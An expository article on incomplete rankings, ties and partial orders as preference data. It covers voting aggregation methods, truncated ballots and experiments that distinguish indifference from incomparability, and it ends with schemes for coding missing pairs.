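# Incomplete and Partial Rankings as Preference Data: Representation, Aggregation and Missing Comparisons

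## Kinds of ranking data and the basic ways of combining them

Ranking data record the order in which people prefer a set of items, such as candidates in an election, products in a shop or grant proposals before a committee. Social choice theorists study how a group should turn its members' opinions into one decision, while statisticians look for patterns in a collection of rankings and try to predict new ones. Voting theory took shape in 18th-century France with Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, and much of it still assumes that each voter ranks every candidate.

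Few real collections of preference data contain a full ranking from every person. People name only some favourites, compare only two items, or sort everything into rough groups. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield, 2018) describes ties and gaps as "the rule rather than the exception" in group decisions. Methods that assume full rankings therefore need a rule for handling missing entries, or they must be replaced.

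### Four answers to one question

A town has money for one of four projects and asks four residents what they prefer.

| Resident | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ruth | Library first, then park, then pool, then theatre |
| Omar | Two favourites: pool first, park second |
| Ines | The park is better than the library |
| Karl | Upper tier: library and pool. Lower tier: park and theatre |

Four projects make six pairs. Ruth's answer orders all six, and Ines's orders one. Karl puts one project above the other in four pairs and treats the projects as equal in the remaining two. Omar's answer is harder to count because he wrote down only one comparison, pool over park, but most readers would assume that he also prefers both to the library and the theatre.

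Any such answer reflects the person's attitude to each pair of items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines these attitudes using one relation, "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers a to b if she finds a at least as good as b but not b at least as good as a. She is indifferent if both statements hold. If neither holds, the two items are incomparable for her, meaning that she does not think either is better or that they are equally good. A resident might feel this way about a library and a swimming pool because they serve different purposes.

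Economists and decision theorists commonly assume completeness, which means that at least one of the two statements holds for every pair. This assumption rules out incomparability and is stronger than daily life requires. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who has to pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best does not need to compare the other four with each other.

A missing pair is a gap in the recorded data, whatever the person's actual preference. Ines's answer has five missing pairs. For each one, she may firmly prefer one project, be indifferent between the two, or find them incomparable, and telling these cases apart requires more evidence.

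### The types of record

Ruth gave a complete ranking, a strict order of all the items with no ties. There are n! complete rankings of n items (n × (n−1) × … × 1), so 24 for four items and 3,628,800 for ten.

Ines gave an incomplete ranking, which orders only some of the items. Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz (2016), in *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings*, write such a ranking as a chain a₁ > a₂ > … > aₖ, where k is at least two and smaller than the number of items. The shortest case is a single pairwise comparison. They describe these rankings as hard to work with because the subset of items can change from one person to the next.

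Karl's tiers form a bucket order. A bucket order divides all the items into a sequence of groups, called buckets. Items in the same bucket tie, and every item in an earlier bucket precedes every item in a later one (*A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings*, 2026). A complete ranking is a bucket order with one item in each bucket.

Omar gave a top-k list with k = 2. Every unlisted item is usually taken to rank below every listed one, which makes the list a bucket order with k single items on top and one bucket holding the rest at the bottom. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) counts n!/(n−k)! such lists, so Omar had 12 to choose from. A list that leaves out just one item is a complete ranking, since only one place remains for that item. *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* (2024) gives an example with three items, where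 the top-2 list "a over b" expresses the same preferences as "a over b over c". In elections, a record like Omar's is usually called a truncated ballot.

Partial orders include all of these. A partial order is a set of strict preferences in which, if a is above b, then b is not above a, and if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c. Some pairs may stay unordered. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) arranges the types by generality: every complete ranking is a bucket order, and every bucket order is a partial order, but not the reverse. It uses a test to separate bucket orders from other partial orders. In a bucket order, whenever a is above b, any third item must be below a or above b (or both). Ines's answer fails this test because she puts the park above the library but puts the pool neither below the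 park nor above the library. If her blanks were ties, the pool would tie with both, so the park and the library would have to tie with each other, which contradicts the only preference she stated.

Four items have 24 complete rankings, 75 bucket orders and 219 partial orders. Someone who said only that they prefer the library to the park and the pool to the theatre would have given a partial order that fits none of the narrower types.

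### "Partial" and "incomplete"

Authors use "partial" and "incomplete" in conflicting ways. For Sibony and colleagues, a partial ranking is a bucket order, while an incomplete ranking covers only a subset of the items. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022), in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, call a ballot partial when the voter stops ranking before the last candidate. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* uses "partial" only for rankings with ties, but notes that the word sometimes includes incomplete rankings and even ratings.

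*A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) separates two questions that are cleaner to ask apart, whether a ranking relates every pair of items and whether it contains ties. A ranking can be incomplete and also have ties. In Yoo and colleagues' example, (1, 2, 2, •, 4), the first object leads, the second and third share second place, the fifth comes after them and the fourth has no position. PrefLib, an online library of preference data, uses a similar classification, and its *Format Specification* has four file types for rankings, which are strict or with ties and complete or incomplete.

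From here on, "incomplete ranking" means an order of only some of the items, "partial ranking" means a bucket order, and "partial order" means the general relation.

### Completions

A completion of a record is a complete ranking that respects every strict preference in it. Mathematicians also call this a linear extension or total extension. The number of completions is a rough measure of how much the record leaves open.

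Ines's comparison is consistent with 12 of the 24 complete rankings. Swapping the park and the library in any ranking gives another ranking with those two in the opposite order, so the 24 rankings form 12 pairs, and Ines's answer rules out one ranking in each pair. By the same reasoning, an order of k items out of n is consistent with n!/k! complete rankings, so a resident who ordered three of the four projects would leave four possible rankings.

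| Record | Strict preferences | Ties | Missing pairs | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Karl | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Omar, unlisted projects tied at the bottom | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Omar, only what he wrote | 1 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Ines | 1 | 0 | 5 | 12 |

Replacing a record with its set of completions loses the difference between a tie and a missing pair. Karl's four completions come from breaking each of his ties in both directions, and there would still be four if he had never compared the library with the pool, or the park with the theatre. Brandenburg and colleagues accept this openly. In their model, a voter takes any order that does not contradict her preferences, without penalty, whether she considers the unordered candidates equal or incomparable.

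### Combining complete rankings

A profile is the collection of everyone's records. When all the records are complete rankings, the simplest way to combine them is to compare items two at a time and count the voters who prefer each. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, define the margin of a over b as the number of voters who rank a above b minus the number who rank b above a. If the margin is positive, a beats b in a majority comparison. An item that beats every other item is a Condorcet winner.

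The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through a profile of 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C > D |
| 5 | A > C > B > D |
| 7 | B > D > C > A |
| 6 | C > B > D > A |

C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner. A has the most first places, eight, but 13 of the 21 voters put A last.

Borda proposed awarding points instead. With n candidates, the Borda count gives n−1 points for each first place, n−2 for each second place and so on down to zero. B has seven first places, nine seconds and five thirds, so it gets 7×3 + 9×2 + 5×1 = 44 points. C gets 38, A 24 and D 20, so B wins.

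The two methods pick different winners here because Condorcet's method uses only the winner of each contest, whereas Borda's also takes account of the margin. B loses to C by one vote but beats D by 21 to 0. On complete rankings, the margins provide all the information needed for the Borda count. B's margins are 5, −1 and 21, which sum to 25; C's sum to 13. Each candidate takes part in three contests of 21 votes, or 63 votes in all, and its Borda score is 63 plus the sum of its margins, divided by two. For B that is (63 + 25)/2 = 44. Borda and Condorcet themselves began the argument over which of the two candidates should win, and the encyclopedia describes it as unsettled.

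A Condorcet winner need not exist. If three voters rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Ding and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in 6,050 of 22,477 polls (27 percent) from an online voting service, but in only 2 of 458 elections in another collection. The polls averaged about 27 voters and ten candidates, while the elections averaged nearly 75,000 voters and six candidates. Pairwise ties are more likely with fewer voters, which probably explains part of the gap.

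Margins also lose information when voters leave blanks or declare ties. With 21 complete rankings, a margin of 5 must come from a 13 to 8 split. Ding and colleagues point out that in an incomplete profile, a margin of 2 may come from two voters against none or from four against two.

### Where the gaps come from

Rankings are most commonly incomplete because the list of candidates is long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters find it hard to distinguish between many candidates. Some ballots also limit how many candidates voters may rank. Tomlinson and colleagues report that the limit is three in Oakland, four in Alaska and five in New York City, while voters in Maine may rank everyone on the ballot. They distinguish this forced truncation from voluntary truncation, where the voter chooses to stop early. A limit truncates rankings only when there are enough candidates.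 *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) counts a Minneapolis election as truncated only when it has five or more candidates, because a voter who ranks three of four candidates has implicitly ranked the fourth last.

New York's 2025 Democratic primary for mayor shows both kinds of truncation. Voters could rank up to five candidates, and NYC Votes' *The Impact of Ranked Choice Voting on New Yorkers* says they could also vote for just one. FairVote's *New York voters love ranked choice voting* (2025), which draws on the certified results, reports that they ranked 3.5 candidates on average. About 48 percent used all five places, and their ballots don't show where they would have stopped without the limit. Another 22 percent ranked a single candidate. In a poll described in FairVote's *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries*, 87 percent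 of the voters who ranked only one candidate said they liked only that one. FairVote campaigns for ranked choice voting, but the answer is still informative. For most of these voters, a blank meant something close to "worse than my choice", but it didn't show how they would order the remaining candidates.

Outside elections, people often leave an item out because they never encountered it. Customers choose among the products a shop shows them, and different races have different entrants. Sibony and colleagues mention catalogues of around 10,000 items, of which each user ranks only a tiny part. Committees create such gaps deliberately when they split a long list of proposals among several judges. Some people also decline to answer without saying why.

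### Two problems

The first difficulty is deciding how to interpret unranked items. PrefLib has the ballots of 43,942 voters on 12 candidates from Dublin North's 2002 election. It stores them both as the voters filled them in and with all unranked candidates tied at the bottom. It labels the second version "imbued", its term for data to which someone has added information. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) instead completes short ballots based on how other voters with the same top choices continued their rankings. Yoo and colleagues infer nothing about unranked objects.

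The choice can decide the result even in the town's small profile. If only the residents' stated preferences count, the library beats the park by two votes to one, the pool by one to none (Karl ties them) and the theatre by two to none, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the library and the theatre are instead placed below Omar's two favourites, the park and the pool, he adds one vote for each favourite over the library. Both contests are then tied, and the town has no Condorcet winner.

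The other difficulty is combining records that cover different items. Three residents compared the library with the park, but only two compared it with the pool, and the margin is one in both cases. Ruth influences the result for all six pairs, and Ines for only one. Yoo and colleagues cite evidence that, under one well-known measure of disagreement, a few judges can override a large majority by evaluating more objects. Anyone designing a method for incomplete profiles therefore has to decide whether a person's influence should grow with the number of items she ranks.

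## Indifferent, unable to compare, or never asked

Ines compared the park with the library and said nothing about the pool or the theatre. If nobody asked her about them, the simplest remedy is to ask, since she may have a firm preference that would supply the missing comparison. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) lists insufficient information as one reason to model someone's preferences as incomplete. In that case, the model is incomplete because the analyst doesn't know the person's preferences, not because the person lacks them.

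Suppose instead that Ines has studied the plans for the pool and the theatre and still won't put either first. She is either indifferent between them or unable to compare them, which economists usually call being indecisive. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, suggests that a policy maker can decide at once if people are indifferent, but may do better to wait and inform them if they are indecisive.

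Making everyone name a single favourite hides both indifference and inability to compare. In Gerasimou's example, Anna prefers planting trees to building a playground, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each has to pick one, Basel and Cora may both pick the playground. It would then win by two votes to one, although nobody prefers it. If Basel and Cora can tick both options, tree planting wins.

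### The small-improvement test

Karl put the library and the pool together in his upper tier. To find out whether he considers them equally good or incomparable, the town could offer him a slightly better library, one that stays open an extra hour, and check that he prefers it to the original. If he considers the original library and the pool equally good, he should prefer the better library to the pool. If he doesn't, he must find the original two incomparable, since he didn't prefer either one.

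The reasoning relies only on transitivity. Let a and b be the two options and a⁺ the improved version of a, and suppose a and b are equally good. Then a⁺ is at least as good as a, and a is at least as good as b, so a⁺ is at least as good as b. If b were also at least as good as a⁺, then a, which is at least as good as b, would be at least as good as a⁺, and a⁺ would not be an improvement. So a⁺ is strictly better than b.

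Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It appeals because most people can recognise the pattern in themselves. For someone torn between two careers, a slightly higher salary in one doesn't usually settle the choice, though it would if they valued the two exactly equally.

### Differences too small to notice

The test fails if indifference is not transitive, and it might not be, because people cannot detect very small differences. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. If each cup in a row has one grain more than the last, a drinker cannot tell any two neighbouring cups apart, yet she may strongly prefer the first cup to the last. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders to describe such preferences. In a semiorder each item has a value u, and a person prefers a to b only if u(a) exceeds u(b) by more than a fixed threshold.

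Suppose Karl has a threshold of 5 and values the library at 50, the pool at 53 and the library with the extra hour at 56. He prefers the library with the extra hour to the original, because the gap is 6. He has no preference between the pool and either library, because both gaps are 3. Karl gives the same answers that were supposed to show incomparability, even though all three options lie on one scale and he only has trouble telling nearby values apart.

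A second improvement answers much of this objection. In a semiorder, if x is above y and y is above z, any fourth item must be below x or above z. Suppose Karl prefers two extra hours to one and one extra hour to none. He doesn't prefer the pool to the original library, so he must prefer the library with two extra hours to the pool. If he still can't rank those two, a fixed threshold doesn't explain his answers.

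Semiorders also cannot represent someone who prefers the library to the park and the pool to the theatre but has no other preferences. Whichever of the library and the pool has the higher value would have to be preferred to both the park and the theatre. Of the 219 partial orders on four items, 183 are semiorders. Of the rest, 12 consist of two separate comparisons like these, and 24 consist of a chain of three items and a fourth unrelated to them.

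But the threshold might not be fixed. Karl may notice a one-hour difference when he compares two libraries, and miss much larger differences when he compares a library with a pool. If the threshold can grow as the options become less alike, it is hard to say how poor discrimination differs from incomparability.

### Several utility functions at once

A single utility function gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared, so it cannot represent incomparability. Theorists instead use a set of utility functions. Option a is at least as good as b if and only if u(a) ≥ u(b) for every function u in the set. The person is indifferent if every function gives the two options equal values, and she finds them incomparable if one function gives a the higher value and another gives b the higher value.

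A councillor might score the four projects on their benefit to children and their benefit to older residents, but have no rate for trading one benefit against the other.

| Project | Children | Older residents |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 3 | 8 |
| Pool | 8 | 3 |
| Park | 2 | 7 |
| Theatre | 7 | 2 |

She prefers the library to the park and the pool to the theatre, because both scores agree. The scores conflict on the other four pairs. No semiorder can produce this pattern of two separate comparisons. An extra hour might raise the library's scores to 4 and 9, making it better than before but still incomparable with the pool. If further hours helped only older residents, the library and the pool would remain incomparable no matter how many hours were added.

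Most people would accept some trade between the two groups. Let w be the weight on children and 1 − w the weight on older residents. The library then scores 8 − 5w and the pool 3 + 5w. A councillor with one exact weight has one utility function and can rank everything. Suppose instead that she considers any weight from 0.45 to 0.55 reasonable. The library and the pool are still incomparable, because the library scores higher when w is below 0.5 and the pool scores higher when w is above it. But she prefers the library with the extra hour to the pool, because it scores at least 6.25 at every weight in that range and the pool scores at most 5.75.

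That councillor would look indifferent in the small-improvement test, although she isn't, because the improvement is too large compared with her uncertainty about the weights. Raising both of the library's scores by 0.2 instead would show that she can't compare the options. The improvement has to be big enough for the person to notice but small enough not to outweigh her uncertainty.

Robert Aumann began this line of work in 1962 by dropping completeness from the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used for choices among lotteries. He showed that one utility function can agree with all of a person's strict preferences, but that function also ranks the pairs she left unordered. Efe Ok showed in 2002 how a list of utility functions can represent preferences that are not too incomplete. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok proved that if preferences over lotteries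 satisfy the usual axioms except completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Özgür Evren and Ok extended the theory beyond lotteries in 2011 and studied when the functions can be continuous.

Incompleteness can also come from beliefs. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) describe a model by Truman Bewley in which a person has one utility function and a set of probabilities. She prefers one bet to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Someone choosing an insurance policy may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill, or unsure how much risk she is willing to bear. Information about illness would help only with the first uncertainty.

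### Reading indecision from choices

Economists often observe what people choose but not what they think. Their standard consistency condition for choices is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). When people may pick several options from a menu, WARP requires that someone who picks a when b is available, and picks b from a second menu that contains a, also picks a from the second menu. Anyone who satisfies WARP behaves as if her preferences were complete.

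In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) replaced WARP with a weaker condition, which *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes as a non-inferiority axiom. Roughly, a person must pick an option if none of her picks has proved better than it. More exactly, she must pick an option b from a menu if, for each option she picks there, she has picked b from some menu containing that option. People satisfy this condition if they pick every option that nothing else on the menu beats.

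Three options are enough to show the difference: the library, the pool and "library+", which is the library with the extra hour. Everyone in the table prefers library+ to the library. Each column gives a different attitude to the library and the pool, and the choices that follow from it. The two people who can't compare the library with the pool can't compare library+ with the pool either.

| Menu | Equally good | Incomparable, picks everything unbeaten | Incomparable, postpones unless one option is best |
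|---|---|---|---|
| Library, pool | Both | Both | Postpones |
| Library, library+ | Library+ | Library+ | Library+ |
| Library+, pool | Library+ | Both | Postpones |
| All three | Library+ | Library+ and pool | Postpones |

The small-improvement test can also be carried out with menus. When library+ is added to a menu of the library and the pool, a person who found those two equally good drops both. A person who could not compare them, and who picks every option that no other option beats, drops only the library. She now picks the pool but not the library, although she picked both when they were the only options. WARP forbids this reversal, and Eliaz and Ok read it as a sign of indecisiveness.

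Gerasimou restates their criterion as follows. A person can be indifferent between two options only if she picks both or rejects both whenever both are available. She is indecisive if she picks only one of them from a menu that contains both, but picks the other from a different menu that contains both.

The "only if" matters because the person in the middle column picks library+ and the pool together every time, yet she isn't indifferent between them. Her choices reveal this only when the ordinary library is on the menu, because library+ eliminates it and the pool doesn't. Eliaz and Ok therefore consider only preferences they call regular, in which every incomparable pair has a third option that the person can strictly rank against one member of the pair but cannot compare with the other.

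Many preferences fail this regularity condition when there are few options. Gerasimou counted the incomplete preferences that also contain some indifference. With three options, there are 3 such preferences, and none is regular. With four, 54 of 85 are regular, and with six, 80 percent are.

Assuming regularity doesn't fully secure the distinction between indifference and incomparability either. Someone who picks every unbeaten option uses only her strict preferences. As Gerasimou points out, she would make the same choices from every menu if all her indifferences turned into incomparabilities. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) finds that regularity places no further restriction on the choices such preferences can explain. An analyst therefore can't use those choices to test the assumption and has to adopt it on other grounds.

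The approach also assumes that preferences are transitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* found both incompleteness and intransitivity in its data on choice under uncertainty, and notes that no model allowing both has yet been applied to data. If a person's strict preferences can form a cycle, a reversal between menus could have more than one cause. Choices that vary randomly from one occasion to the next pose another difficulty, and *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) adapts Eliaz and Ok's method to handle them.

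### Paying to postpone

Outside the laboratory, people who can't decide often walk away. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

In the last column of the table, the person chooses when some option is at least as good as every other on the menu, and otherwise postpones. Gerasimou calls this dominant choice and derives a cleaner test from it. The person is indifferent between two options if she always picks or rejects them together and sometimes picks them, and indecisive if she never picks either one while both are available. Under this rule, replacing an indifference with an incomparability changes what she does, so the test needs no regularity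 assumption.

Inferring incomplete preferences from postponement requires that people postpone because they can't compare the options. They might also postpone because they dislike everything on offer, want more information or can't be bothered. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that postponement alone can't identify incomplete preferences. They cite Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Waiting may resolve tentative incompleteness but may leave a conflict of values unchanged.

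A small charge for postponing a choice helps separate indifference from inability to compare. A person who finds two options equally good loses nothing by taking either now, so she has no reason to pay for a delay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) built their experiment in *Are preferences complete?* on this idea. Each subject considered a sure amount of money and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Subjects could commit to one immediately and receive a small bonus, or keep both available and choose a week later. If a subject gave up the bonus on both the sure amount and the lottery in order to wait, Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted the pair as incomparable.

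They concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete", and their findings on risk aversion held when they allowed for this. Danan (2005) reports in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that the amount of indecisiveness was stable across lotteries with different levels of risk.

The bonus is a small improvement, so plain indifference explains these results poorly. An expected change of mind is harder to rule out. A subject might know exactly what she prefers today, suspect that she will feel differently in a week, and pay to keep her options open. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that Danan and Ziegelmeyer have to assume a link between incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility.

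### An urn with unknown contents

Cettolin and Riedl looked for a pattern of choices that complete preferences could not produce. Their subjects chose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out. Urn B had an unknown mix. Urn A had a known mix that changed over 21 decisions, from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Subjects could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

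Someone who treats Urn B as having one definite chance of winning should be indifferent at most once, when Urn A offers the same chance. But if they think Urn B could contain anything from 30 to 70 red balls, and can't narrow this down, they can't rank the two urns for a range of mixes in Urn A. About half the subjects chose the indifference option more than once.

A threshold for noticing differences could produce the same pattern, so Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment in which a sure payment replaced Urn B. If subjects had been unable to tell nearby chances apart, they should again have ticked the indifference box several times, but they hardly ever ticked it more than once. The published version of the study, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), also rules out choice mistakes and intransitive indifference as explanations. This is the best available reply to the semiorder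 objection, though it applies only to gaps that come from uncertain beliefs, not to conflicts like the councillor's.

Some people may like to let chance decide. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that when Cettolin and Riedl put a small price on randomising, half of the subjects who had used the option repeatedly never paid and about a third always did. Cettolin and Riedl treat those who never paid as indecisive and those who always paid as preferring to randomise. The initial figure of one half therefore probably overstates how many subjects had incomplete preferences.

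### Forced and free choice

If forced answers hide incomparability, they should also be less consistent, because a person with no preference has nothing to base consistent answers on. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this in two experiments at the University of St Andrews. Subjects saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a range of five. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

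One in four subjects won a headset. For each winner, the researchers drew one menu at random and asked for a final choice from it. In the first experiment, winners started with £7, lost £4 if they switched to a different headset and lost £1 if they had postponed. In the second, they started with £8, lost £6 for switching and lost 50 pence for having postponed.

About 35 percent of the free-choice group postponed at least once, and those subjects did so on roughly 12 menus each. Costa-Gomes and colleagues looked for cycles in the choices subjects made. Of the 154 free-choice subjects, 71 percent had no cycles, compared with 57 percent of the 128 forced-choice subjects (p = 0.018). The gap was 14 points in each experiment, but it was significant at the usual 5 percent level only in the combined data.

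Part of that gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The researchers corrected for this by simulating random choices on the same menus and subtracting the share of simulated subjects who happened to be consistent. The corrected rates were 61 percent with free choice and 57 percent with forced choice, a much smaller gap of four percentage points.

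Results from a personality questionnaire more strongly support the idea that indecision was responsible. In the forced-choice group, 70 percent of the most decisive third of subjects were fully consistent, compared with 47 percent of the most indecisive third. In the free-choice group, the figures were 72 and 78 percent, respectively. Having to choose seems to have made indecisive people less consistent and made little difference to decisive ones.

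Some individual records closely resemble Schelling's visit to the bookshop. One subject chose headset v over w and y, and z over w and y, but postponed the choice when v and z appeared together. For more than 80 percent of the subjects who postponed, dominant choice with incomplete preferences fitted the data better than ordinary utility maximisation. The fit was perfect for 30 percent of them.

Subjects don't seem to have delayed their choices to get more information. They postponed at similar rates in the first experiment, where they could try on the headsets before their final choice, and in the second, where they could not. Among the forced-choice subjects, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 percent with each menu, so some of them may have been working out their preferences during the experiment.

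Nielsen and Rigotti asked people about incomparability more directly. Over 1,300 subjects compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could state a preference, say that they were indifferent or say that they didn't know. The researchers used the answers to estimate each subject's preferences, then paid subjects according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. Subjects therefore had a reason to leave out comparisons that might distort the estimate.

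In the main sample, 39 percent said at least once that they couldn't rank two bets, but they did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. Incomparability and indifference appeared to be different states. Subjects reported incomparability most often when the bets were far apart, and these answers took them the longest. Options too similar to tell apart should show the opposite pattern, so this result also counts against a simple threshold.

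Subjects' beliefs explained little of the incomparability. Among subjects who were certain of the chance of a verb, 36 percent reported incomparability, compared with 43 percent of those who were not. When the researchers told subjects the exact probability, the share reporting incomparability stayed the same. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness came from subjects' uncertainty about their own tastes, in this case their attitude to risk. More complicated and ambiguous bets raised the share reporting incomparability to 76 percent.

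The same subjects also compared the same bets without the option to say that they were indifferent or didn't know. Violations of transitivity became far more common, and indifference and incomparability accounted for about a third of them. Between the two versions, 95 percent of subjects reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti call this indirectly revealed incompleteness. The label may be too strong because, as they acknowledge, carelessness and changing tastes can also produce reversals. But people reversed themselves most on the questions that other subjects most often declined to answer, which supports Nielsen and Rigotti's reading.

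Indifference is another possible cause of changing answers, since a person who finds two lotteries equally good can switch between them without contradicting herself. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) repeatedly showed subjects the same menus of lotteries and examined whether their choices fit utility theory once it allowed for indifference.

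How a question is asked also affects a forced answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* discusses experiments that compare choosing between two options with "matching", where a person adjusts one option until it is as good as the other. The two procedures should agree, but people give the more prominent criterion more weight when they choose. The councillor might adjust the library until it matched the pool and then pick the pool anyway, because benefits to children come to mind first. A record of her choice would show a strict preference but not how she reached it. Data for aligning AI systems have the same gap when annotators must pick the better of two responses, because an annotator who finds them incomparable cannot record that.

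### All three attitudes in one experiment

An experimenter who wants to separate strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness in the same person has to let that person pick several options and also let them pick none. Gerasimou's subjects chose among six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants. They saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and could tick as many pairs as they liked. After exclusions, the sample included 138 subjects who had to tick at least one pair on every menu and 135 who could tick none and postpone the choice.

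The payments gave people a reason to answer carefully. Everyone started with £2.40. A subject who ticked every pair on the menu that counted received one at random, which should not bother someone indifferent among them. Postponing cost 30 pence, and switching to a pair she hadn't ticked cost £1.20.

Subjects postponed choosing on 12 percent of two-option menus but only 4 percent of four-option menus. Just over half postponed at least once. Among free-choice subjects, 13 percent chose in a way perfectly consistent with utility maximisation, compared with 4 percent of forced-choice subjects. Unlike the gap in the headset experiments, this gap didn't shrink when Gerasimou corrected for the smaller number of choices.

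He then compared each person's answers with three models: utility maximisation, choosing every unbeaten option, and dominant choice. A model counted as a good fit if it was within five decisions of explaining all 50, with partial credit when a person's picks overlapped with the predicted ones. In simulations, random choices fell far short of that standard.

| Best-fitting model | Forced choice (138) | Free choice (135) |
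|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 61 | 30 |
| Incomplete preferences, picks everything unbeaten | 16 | 7 |
| Incomplete preferences, dominant choice | 0 | 37 |
| None of the three | 61 | 61 |

Utility maximisation was the best fit for 33 percent of subjects, and one of the models with incomplete preferences was the best fit for 22 percent. Ties between utility maximisation and another model were counted as utility maximisation, so the 22 percent figure is conservative. In the free-choice group, incomplete preferences were the better explanation for 44 people and complete preferences for 30.

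Indifference was also common. About four in five of the subjects who fitted a model appeared to be indifferent between at least two pairs of gift cards. Of the 37 who fitted the dominant choice model, 30 showed both indifference and indecisiveness. Of the 23 who chose every unbeaten option, 16 had preferences regular enough for Eliaz and Ok's criterion to apply. The evidence of indifference is weaker for those 16, because they would have made the same choices if they were never indifferent.

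The labels were not very stable in the free-choice group. Gerasimou split each person's decisions into a first and second half, and only 15 of the 74 classified subjects fitted the same model in both halves and overall. Seventeen moved from incomplete preferences in the first half to utility maximisation in the second, while eight moved the other way. Some of these people may have been unable to compare the options only until they formed a preference, which would fit Sen's tentative kind of incomparability. If so, a record from early in the session would have contained gaps that a later one did not.

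The forced-choice group ticked every option on 8.5 percent of menus, compared with 6.9 percent in the free-choice group. Gerasimou suggests that some people tick everything when they face a hard decision and can't postpone it. A tie on a form that doesn't let people postpone the choice may therefore mean that the person couldn't compare the options, and any numerical code for ties will record it as a judgement of equality.

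## How a missing pair is recorded, and what recording it as a tie does

Karl put the library and the pool in the same tier. Ines never mentioned the pool. Someone entering their answers in a spreadsheet has to fill in the "library and pool" cell for both of them, and may well enter zero each time. Karl's zero records his judgement that the two projects are equal, while Ines's is a placeholder for a comparison she didn't give.

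### Codes for a pair

Many methods for combining rankings start from a pairwise matrix, which has a row and a column for every item. The entry in row a and column b is +1 if the person prefers a to b and −1 if she prefers b to a. Suppose a fifth resident, Lena, finds the park and the pool equally good, prefers both to the library and hasn't seen the plans for the theatre. With 0 for a tie and a question mark for a missing pair, her matrix looks like this:

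| | Library | Park | Pool | Theatre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | – | −1 | −1 | ? |
| Park | +1 | – | 0 | ? |
| Pool | +1 | 0 | – | ? |
| Theatre | ? | ? | ? | – |

Other coding schemes came from measures of agreement. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs that two people order the same way, subtracts the number they order in opposite ways and divides by the total number of pairs. Tau-b, a later version for rankings with ties, codes a tie as 0 and has no code for a missing pair. As Yoo and colleagues explain, Emond and Mason instead entered +1 in both cells for a tied pair, treating a tie as a positive statement of agreement, which leaves 0 free for missing pairs. Chebotarev and Shamis, in *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*, use a scale from 0 to 1 and leave the entry undefined if the person reports no opinion.

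| Entry in row a, column b | a better | b better | Tie | Missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b | +1 | −1 | 0 | No code |
| Emond and Mason, as extended by Yoo and colleagues | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Chebotarev and Shamis | 1 | 0 | ½ | Undefined |

None of these schemes has a code for incomparability. If a form lets people answer "I can't compare these", the analyst needs a fifth code to distinguish that answer from a missing one. In an appendix, Ding and colleagues separately count the voters who strictly prefer one candidate, those who are indifferent and those who find the two noncomparable, but they count unranked candidates as noncomparable.

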